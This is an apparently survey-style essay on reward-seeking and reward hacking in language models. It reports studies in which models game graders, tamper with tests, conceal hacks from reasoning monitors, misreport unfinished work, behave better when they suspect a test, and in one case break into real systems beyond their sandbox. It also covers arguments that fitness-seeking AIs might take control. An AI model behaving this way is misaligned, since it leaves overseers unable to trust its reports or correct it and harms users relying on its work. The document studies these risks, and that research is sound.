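Warnings of review didn't stop it either. When the prompt included the percentage of responses that would be audited, the model responded somewhat to the figure but sometimes followed the field even when an audit was almost certain. In another version, a warning stated in the prompt was that a human would read the model's reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, the model convinced itself that the warning was a bluff because the dataset was probably too large for anyone to check.

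The reactions to these warnings are more informative than the trend across checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues included a similar odd-or-even task among five further tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt or hide the grading script among the model's files. The early checkpoint was more reward-seeking on two tests, the late checkpoint was on two others, and they tied on the fifth. The researchers suspect that the late checkpoint's long speculation about the purpose of each test distorted the results. The toy environment is open to the same distortion, so the experiments with invented documents are better evidence that reward-seeking grew.

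Released o3 followed the stray field less often, presumably because of its safety training. It is uncertain whether this training removed the motive or hid it. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, OpenAI found that the training cut misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent and reasoning about oversight from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. In an impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. OpenAI notes that a model could get through safety training by adjusting its guesses about what the grader rewards, and could also learn to stop writing those guesses down.

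### Does the model want reward for its own sake?

Turner's account of learning can explain these results. If a model already has thoughts about graders, and acting on them earns reward, training will strengthen them as it did the thoughts about rubbish. His expectation that reward would matter only a little looks weaker, at least for o3 before its safety training, because by the end of that run the model's belief about the grader could determine whether it kept its word.

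Some people who work with these models still favour an explanation based on habit. In the LessWrong discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant argues that Claude Opus is "just obeying an overpowering urge" to appear successful, and that it readily agrees its users dislike this but carries on. Another participant replies by citing the experiments with invented documents. Those experiments are evidence against a fixed habit in o3, since changing the model's belief changed its behaviour, but they didn't include Claude.

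Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This suggests that Claude's beliefs about grading affect what it does, but it doesn't show whether Claude would side with a grader against its users.

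A model might also seek reward as a means to something else. If it had another goal and expected low scores to lead to retraining, it would try to please the grader to protect that goal. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking because they produce the same behaviour while the grader has power over the model. The two motives could lead to very different behaviour once the grader loses that power.

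In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argues that the stray field tests a model's honesty. A model with a hidden long-term plan would be foolish to reveal its misalignment over one odd number, so a model that follows the field probably just wants reward in the current task. One of the researchers disagrees, because o3 had not yet been trained to appear well behaved and so had little reason to see the choice as risky. It might also have judged, correctly, that nobody would do expensive retraining over such a small offence. The researcher doubts that o3 was pursuing a coherent long-term plan, but thinks current methods can't distinguish the two motives.

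None of these experiments made a model choose between the grader's approval and the reward itself, which is the choice that defines Turner's reward optimiser. In the promise test, the model had to do what it predicted the grader wanted in order to be rewarded, so approval and reward always went together. A model that aims at approval might ignore a high score that the grader never awarded, while a model that aims at the score would take it from any source. Researchers could distinguish the two by letting a model choose between doing work that its grader would approve of but never score, and writing the top score into its own record while the grader judged the work a failure. Even then, a model that suspected a test might choose whichever option it predicted the researchers wanted to see.

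## Do training and testing remove systems that settle for a trivial solution?

Training and testing should remove most systems whose trivial solution leaves them visibly useless, since nobody wants to use or sell such a system. Developers can do this without knowing whether a system aims at reward. But when a trivial solution earns full reward in training and looks like success to the people testing the system, training reinforces it.

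### Idle machines and addicted animals

Training and testing are most likely to remove systems that settle for the crudest trivial solutions. Suppose a coding assistant learns that an empty file gets the top score. Its developers try it on a few real problems, see that it produces nothing, and either fix the reward and retrain it or drop the project. It would reach the public only if several people all failed to notice that it did no work. If three independent checks each miss such a system 10 percent of the time, one in a thousand gets through. A system that does most of its work properly and cheats occasionally is much harder to catch. If each check misses it 80 percent of the time, about half of such systems get through.

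Tomasik describes a similar process in animals. Reward signals evolved because they led animals to do things that helped them survive and reproduce, and an animal that can fake the signals stops doing those things. Drug addicts who care more about their next hit than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. If a drug were common enough in a species' environment, evolution would eventually favour animals that didn't find it very rewarding. Tomasik also thinks boredom and diminishing returns protect animals, which might otherwise exploit a single source of reward until they died of exhaustion or thirst.

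His example of a machine with this problem is a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. It would achieve little, so its owners would presumably get rid of it. But he isn't sure whether selection is the main reason faked reward is uncommon today, or whether it would be uncommon even among newly created agents.

Evolution removes trivial solutions slowly. Tomasik mentions junk food and contraception, which satisfy human desires without the survival or reproduction that those desires used to bring. But an animal can't have more descendants merely by feeling as though it has them, whereas training selects for a measured score, which a model may be able to fake. Evolution is therefore more like a developer's decision to drop a useless product than like training itself.

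### An edited log file

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to predict which motives will survive training. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern becomes more common in the AI's behaviour if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours actions because they are predicted to lead to some result, which can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one.

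The main example is a coding AI whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. The patterns that training strengthens then influence the AI the company deploys. One can predict how well a motive will do by asking how an AI with that motive would act and whether those actions would lead training to reinforce the motive.

Suppose an AI wants the reward recorded in a log file to be as high as possible. Leaving aside the reward model, its reward comes from ten tests worth one point each. The grader sends its score separately to the log and to the program that updates the AI.

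| What the AI does | Reward in the log | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes eight tests | 8 | 8 |
| Does no work and edits the log | 10 | 0 |
| Passes eight tests and edits the log | 10 | 8 |
| Does no work and makes the grader report 10 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that wants a 10 in the log can get it by editing the log without doing the task, but training gives no credit for this and so favours honest work over it. If the AI passes eight tests and then edits the log, the edit neither reduces nor adds to the reinforcement it receives. Tampering with the grader also puts a 10 in the log, but training selects for it because it raises the score that training uses.

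Selection can stop an AI from editing the log without removing a motive that would lead it to do so. Suppose the AI can't edit the log during training. It can raise the logged number only by passing more tests, which also raises the reward used in training. Training therefore reinforces wanting a high number in the log as strongly as wanting to pass the tests. If the company later gives the AI access to the file, it will have a reason to edit the number and stop working, even though it never did so in training.

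Mallen and Shlegeris mention a related case, the "wireheader", which is an AI that cares about patterns of activity inside itself. During training, those patterns accompany success, much as happiness often accompanies useful behaviour in people. The AI works hard and passes selection, but it would enter Nozick's experience machine if it could.

An AI's motives depend on selection, but also on its earlier training on text and on which motives are simple for a network to represent. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. If training penalises a crude hack a few times, a model may also stop experimenting with anything similar and never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

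### Training that rewards the hack

If a model does find a hack that earns reward, the effects may spread beyond the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack coding tasks became misaligned on unrelated tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the experiment on models with public weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the original design and their own less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

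The researchers first gave models information about three hacks. In one version, they described the hacks in the prompt but asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about them from roughly 70,000 invented documents. The researchers then trained the models on programming problems where all three hacks worked, and tested them for misbehaviour elsewhere.

Each hack was a trivial optimum for the tests. A program could return an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with, exit with a code meaning "success" before the tests ran, or change the test report to mark every test as passed. The researchers chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them. A hack that always worked would therefore earn about twenty times as much test reward as that model's honest attempts.

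When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to hack under most settings, even though the prompt told them not to. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack, but the two gpt-oss models from OpenAI didn't. Olmo's developers publish their training data and methods. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards in two of the tests, along with an overall misalignment score. Each row is a separate training run.

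| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

To find out how much of this came from hacking, the researchers trained more copies in the same way but with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned when it could hack. The result for the smaller model was less certain because its copy without hacks also became somewhat misaligned. Most of the increase in both models came from the test about framing a colleague, so the overall score makes the change look broader than it was.

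Reading the documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't found in their model. In another set of runs, where the researchers accidentally used both the documents and the prompts, the larger gpt-oss model learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell. Learning to hack can lead a model to misbehave in other ways, but it didn't do so reliably in these experiments.

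Whether any wider misbehaviour exposes a model's hacking depends on where the company looks. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experiment in which Anthropic researchers produced a model that hacked in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Someone who tested it only in chat would have had little reason to retrain it.

Developers can try to close the loopholes, but this gets harder as tasks become more difficult to grade. They can also change the instructions, which is called inoculation prompting. Suppose developers instruct a model to solve a problem properly, but fooling the tests gets more reward. Training then weakens the model's motive to follow instructions, because ignoring them is rewarded. If the instructions instead allow the model to pass the tests by any means, it can hack the tests and still follow instructions, so training is less likely to give it a motive for defying its developers.

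The hack remains available, and the model will have practised it. Developers therefore have to check whether the model still hacks once the prompt no longer permits hacking. If it does, that is evidence that the method hasn't fully worked.

### Fitness-seekers

An AI could pass training and testing because its goal is to be selected. Mallen examined such AIs, called fitness-seekers, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). A fitness-seeker's ultimate goal is to have its own patterns of behaviour selected, or to get something that closely leads to selection, such as reward. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 could be one form of fitness-seeking. Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find other fitness-seekers plausible too, because their goals are about as simple and do about as well in training.

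An influence-seeker, for example, wants to be the AI that the company uses, whether or not that brings the most reward. Another kind cares only about the reward that follows its current action. Mallen distinguishes both from schemers, which seek selection only as a means to something else, such as power in the distant future. A schemer has to keep in mind why it is behaving well. If it never needs that extra reasoning during training, the reasoning might gradually disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants to be selected.

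Developers can expose some kinds of these systems more easily than others. In an honest test, they put an AI in an isolated environment and truthfully offer it control of its own training process, including the ability to set its reward to the maximum. This is in effect a working delusion box. An ideal reward-seeker takes the reward even if it knows that the company will then refuse to deploy it, because it cares only about immediate reward. An influence-seeker declines because it would lose its chance to be deployed.

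This makes an AI that settles for a trivial solution unusually easy to catch. Suppose a company trained 100 candidate models, of which 80 were reward-seekers, 15 were good models that had the goals their developers intended, and 5 were influence-seekers. If an honest test caught 90 percent of the reward-seekers and none of the others, 28 models would remain. The share of good models would rise from 15 to 54 percent, but the share of influence-seekers would also rise, from 5 to 18 percent. Repeating the test could remove the remaining reward-seekers, but 5 of the final 20 models would still be influence-seekers. The company should still run the test, but passing it would be weak evidence that a model was good.

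Honest tests may also fail because the AI doesn't trust the developers. It might suspect that they will interrupt it before it receives the promised reward. Developers could earn its trust by keeping their word in other tests, but Mallen doubts that this will always be enough.

Mallen worries more about developers using such tests to retrain a model instead of discarding it. A reward-seeker penalised for taking the reward might learn only to distrust honest tests. Training might also replace it with an influence-seeker or a schemer, either of which would pass the tests. If every attempt to train a good model fails, a company in a race must deploy a model it knows is misaligned, fall behind its rivals, or keep training against the warning signs until they disappear. Mallen expects competition to push companies towards the last option, and thinks a capable enough influence-seeker might then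 try to take control, since no one could replace it afterwards.

No experiment has shown training turning a reward-seeker into an influence-seeker in this way. The argument concerns idealised types, and Mallen expects real AIs to have messier, mixed motives. Some details are also reassuring. A reward-seeking AI that monitors another copy of itself would probably report that copy's misbehaviour, because it cares about its own reward and not the copy's. Developers could use these reports to catch misbehaviour, at least until it became too subtle for them to confirm. A reward-seeker may also keep working after deployment, when nobody is assigning reward, in case it is still in training.

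A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes fitness-seekers as safer than schemers in many ways. Separate instances generally don't share a goal, and many would be easy to satisfy. But it predicts that vastly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk that humans lose control, so developers would eventually have to learn how to avoid creating them.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

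Google has reported a case in which training suppressed the visible signs of hacking more than the hacking itself. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and developers read these thoughts for signs of cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on these thoughts. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of such training.

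During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

These last two figures are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's tasks. If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer telltale words, so a developer who counted those words would have thought hacking was falling steeply when it was increasing.

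The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the reasoning mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. It doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, because training favoured hacks that came with innocent-looking reasoning, and that would have reduced mentions of hacking even if the model had no information that its reasoning was being read.

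Golechha and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when its reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning says about hacking. In some runs, they penalised models for drifting too far from their original behaviour, a common way to keep training stable. These models still learned to hack, but their reasoning more often described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. They also showed less misalignment elsewhere than models trained without the penalty. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised the hack and no longer needed to think about it, which might also be why it affected their other behaviour less.

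The models that reasoned openly about hacking were more misaligned but easier to catch. Those that gave no sign of it were closer to normal in every other respect, so developers would tend to miss them if they relied on either the written reasoning or general misbehaviour to detect hacking.

### What testing before release missed

Companies also test finished models before release and can hold back any that misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much pre-release testing can miss. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

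Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

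The models did real hacking in these incidents, so they didn't settle for a trivial solution, though their belief that they were in a simulation makes their motives harder to judge. The incidents are more informative about detection. Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that finding a model's most worrying behaviour at that stage is still difficult. These models misbehaved only in an unusual situation that the tests hadn't included, whereas an idle system would fail almost any test.

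Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. Such tests are informative only if developers don't train models to pass them. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that repeatedly training a model on tasks that closely resemble a test can give it a separate drive to behave well in tests, or make it better at recognising them. They think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other changes to training can also teach a model to avoid detection, so keeping the tests out of training isn't enough. Mallen therefore wants developers to investigate why a change improved a model's test results before they conclude that its motives are better.

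## How often do current models take a trivial solution when one is available?

Current models take shortcuts anywhere from never to every time, depending on the task, its wording and what researchers count as cheating. Early collections of anecdotes couldn't provide rates, but since late 2025 several teams have recorded every attempt at a fixed set of tasks. Most of the shortcuts they found exploited a weak test or broke a rule about how to do the work. Models seldom altered the measurement itself, except in a study where the researchers gave them control of it.

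### Models that set their own reward

That study, by Africa and Ting, is the closest test of reward tampering. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The models could take a shortcut by giving themselves a high grade whatever they had written.

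The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, an outside measure of the answer set the reward. In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the self-grade condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any extra grade inflation in the self-grade condition comes from the model's control over its reward.

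Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.55 in the honest condition and about 0.92 in the self-grade condition. The models were badly overconfident about their summaries even when they gained nothing by it, and giving them control of the reward added about 0.37 more. For film reviews, inflation was close to zero or negative in the honest condition and about 0.20 in the self-grade condition.

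Some work was still useful even when its grades were inflated. Mistral got most of its sums right, though Llama's summaries got much worse. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks because honest work is less certain to be rewarded.

The study is weak evidence about current frontier models, which are far larger than the models it tested. The prompt also asked the models for a grade, so they could tamper without breaking into anything. The study tests what training does when tampering is possible in every answer, not how often a finished model would look for a way to tamper. For comparison, the models that Anthropic trained on increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward function less than 1 percent of the time.

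### Differences between released models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. The table gives some of the results.

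| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order of the best models is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average of 0.8 percent could come from a model that cheats 20 percent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. Models from the same developer also differ widely. Google's range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

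These rates cover more than trivial solutions, because Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent completed the task, but in a harmful way.

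The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range in its tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Common shortcuts were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. According to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), rates of attempted cheating across the five models ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

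AISI treats its figures as minimums because the language model it used to search the transcripts can miss cases. It found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Everitt and colleagues had expected reward tampering to become more common as agents became more capable. Most of the cheating AISI describes wasn't reward tampering, so its result doesn't refute that prediction, but it is a reason not to assume that cheating in general increases with capability.

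Some tasks produce much higher rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The model used elaborate methods to try to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks produced it.

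### What one accepted cheat does

How often a model takes a trivial solution can also change within a single set of tasks, depending on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing each one's design and analysis before running it.

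Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. The test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task as specified was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. The shortcut was to write a program that gave the wrong answer whenever it recognised the faulty test's input.

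Some agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The table combines results from several of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
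| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, 33 percent of 408 agents cheated. Vaid calls this spontaneous because nobody had suggested a cheat, but the instructions weren't neutral. They told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it from their instructions. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, so one sentence about how the grader worked was enough to make many agents ignore the rule.

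Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid confirmed that seeing the cheat caused the difference by planting one in other experiments. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

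An accepted cheat might spread because it gives other agents permission or because it shows them a method that works. There is evidence for both. The note about the audit left the code unchanged but reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, so acceptance matters. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the AI reviewer had nearly always rejected, so agents can still learn a method from a rejected cheat. Neither explanation accounts for the 14 percent of agents that cheated when the record contained six honest programs that had all failed the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. The agents that saw these failures may have concluded that honest work could not pass.

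Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. When the cheat in the record was unlabelled, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning placed in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

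Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record then worked on a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. On that problem, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. Among new agents that received only an earlier agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating spread between neighbours, reaching 30 percent within a few rounds where honest agents gave no warnings. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

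These high rates measure how readily models put a passing score above an explicit instruction. That is relevant to trivial solutions, but a model can break the instruction without submitting something as trivial as an empty program that passes every test. For example, an agent could do nearly all the intended work by solving the problem correctly, then break the rule by adding one line to satisfy the faulty test.

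### Was it cheating to use a chess engine?

The agents in Vaid's experiments had a clear rule to break, but in other tests the rule is less obvious. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play one game as White against a strong chess program. The prompt said that the test was meant to measure "your ability" to beat the best chess algorithms, and that only a win would score. Astra had access to the chess engine Stockfish, so it could take a shortcut by letting Stockfish choose its moves.

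Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the capacity to do the task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tools. With this definition, Astra played 5 games without using the engine and lost them all.

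The result comes from only five games, but further trials support it. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then ran ten new games with each of the five most promising. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" alone reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. Three very short definitions that mentioned reasoning reduced it to zero, but with one that mentioned only knowledge, the model still used the engine in 3 games out of 10.

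Hoang argues that the original result may not have been cheating. Developers train these models to use tools, so Astra could reasonably have taken "your ability" to include the tools available to it. Failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. But Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player should choose its own moves.

Astra's response to the definition shows that it will follow a clear rule even when this means losing. It doesn't show how Astra understood the original prompt, because a model that knew what the researchers wanted and exploited the vague wording would also have stopped once the wording was clear. Astra didn't mention the engine, which looks suspicious, but the prompt didn't require it to explain its methods. A better test would be to ask other copies of the model, before any game, whether the researchers would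 want them to use an engine. If nearly all of them said no, it would be hard to believe that Astra had misunderstood.

Whether Astra cheated therefore depends on what it understood, but it gamed the specification either way. It met the literal objective of winning without showing the researchers how well it plays, which is what they wanted to measure. This was also a trivial optimum, because a player that copies an engine's moves gets the top score without doing any of the thinking the test was supposed to measure.

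Brendan Long replied to Hoang's post that the need for such precise wording is itself the danger. An experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, but someone who relies on an AI for practical work has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant, not something they forgot to rule out.

Clear rules don't remove all cheating, either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from files in the testing system. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks without it.

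The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate by roughly three-quarters, from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Misunderstanding the rules can't easily explain the cheating that remained. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and they relied less on web searches and more on probing the testing system. Four models cheated more often under a stricter prompt, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so one or two runs could account for the increase.

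Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating. According to Kouremetis, the US standards institute NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs. Cheated passes made up about 15 percent of Kouremetis's ordinary runs (0.371 × 41.5 percent), roughly fifty times that rate. Differences in the models and test setup could explain some of the gap. Auditors may also overlook cheating, and NIST cautions that its transcript review may have missed cases.

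When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models called the attempts wrong less than half the time and often said they were allowed. These answers don't establish why the models cheated, because they could reflect evasion or a genuine misunderstanding. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the same problem for behaviour such as writing expected answers into code. A model that does this might have a real tendency to fake success, follow a crude rule of thumb, or be mistaken about what the user wants.

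### Models that suspect a test

A low cheating rate may also be misleading if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Goodhart Labs, which is developing a benchmark for cheating, found this behaviour in Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how the researchers used an environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut and added one line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

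| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line telling the model that its behaviour was what mattered reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths and hardly affected Fable 5.1. Days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious, and Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first exception. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. Trying a line that said the benchmark measured speed would help to separate that effect from the effect of knowing it was a test.

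If the effect is real, Fable 5.2's rate could be several times lower on any test it recognises than elsewhere. Even the 34 percent measured without the added line may be too low, because the model could still have responded as if it were being tested.

Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across the researchers' whole benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and it hardly cheated at all in most environments. The researchers nearly missed some of this cheating. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. On a closer look, Fable 5.2 had misreported its solutions. The numbers in its code were slightly different from the ones it said it had used, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did.

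As a check, the researchers asked Fable 5.2 to make some code run faster, an ordinary programming task whose grader had known weaknesses. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part that the grader timed, and tailored its program to the examples used for grading. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Gray Swan's rate of 4.1 percent for both models fits this conclusion, but the rates would also be equal if both models recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests.

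Anthropic has its own evidence that awareness of testing affects its models' decisions, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of its safety audits. Another model judged that Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a measured cheating rate for awareness of testing.

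### Shortcuts in everyday use

Records of ordinary use avoid some of this problem, since most of the tasks are real. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests had been converted. Deleting the test made the job look finished, much as an empty list passes a test that checks only the order. But the agent had converted many other tests, so most of the work was real.

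Agents skip work far more often when the user can't easily see whether they did it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text files in five scenarios. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user, so more than half of all runs ended with an undisclosed incomplete review. When agents overclaimed, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. An agent can easily claim a full review without doing one, so this task comes close to having a trivial optimum, although the agents usually did much more than nothing.

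Interference with the measurement itself seems much rarer. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad* draws on 3,607 incidents from user complaints, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. It labelled 217 of them (6.0 percent) as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to complain about a deleted database than about a test that passes when it shouldn't. The 6.0 percent is also a share of complaints, not a rate per task. But the counts match the controlled studies, where models more often find an answer, skip a step or satisfy a faulty test than change how the scoring works.

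Most published rates combine tampering with other kinds of cheating, so they can't be used to confirm this pattern. Two benchmarks from 2026 examine tampering more closely. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) give agents machine-learning tasks and record separately whether an agent changes the code that computes its score and whether it trains on data it wasn't supposed to see. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 models on tasks that offer several shortcuts, from skipping a check to altering functions that affect the evaluation, and at least one Claude model took none of them.

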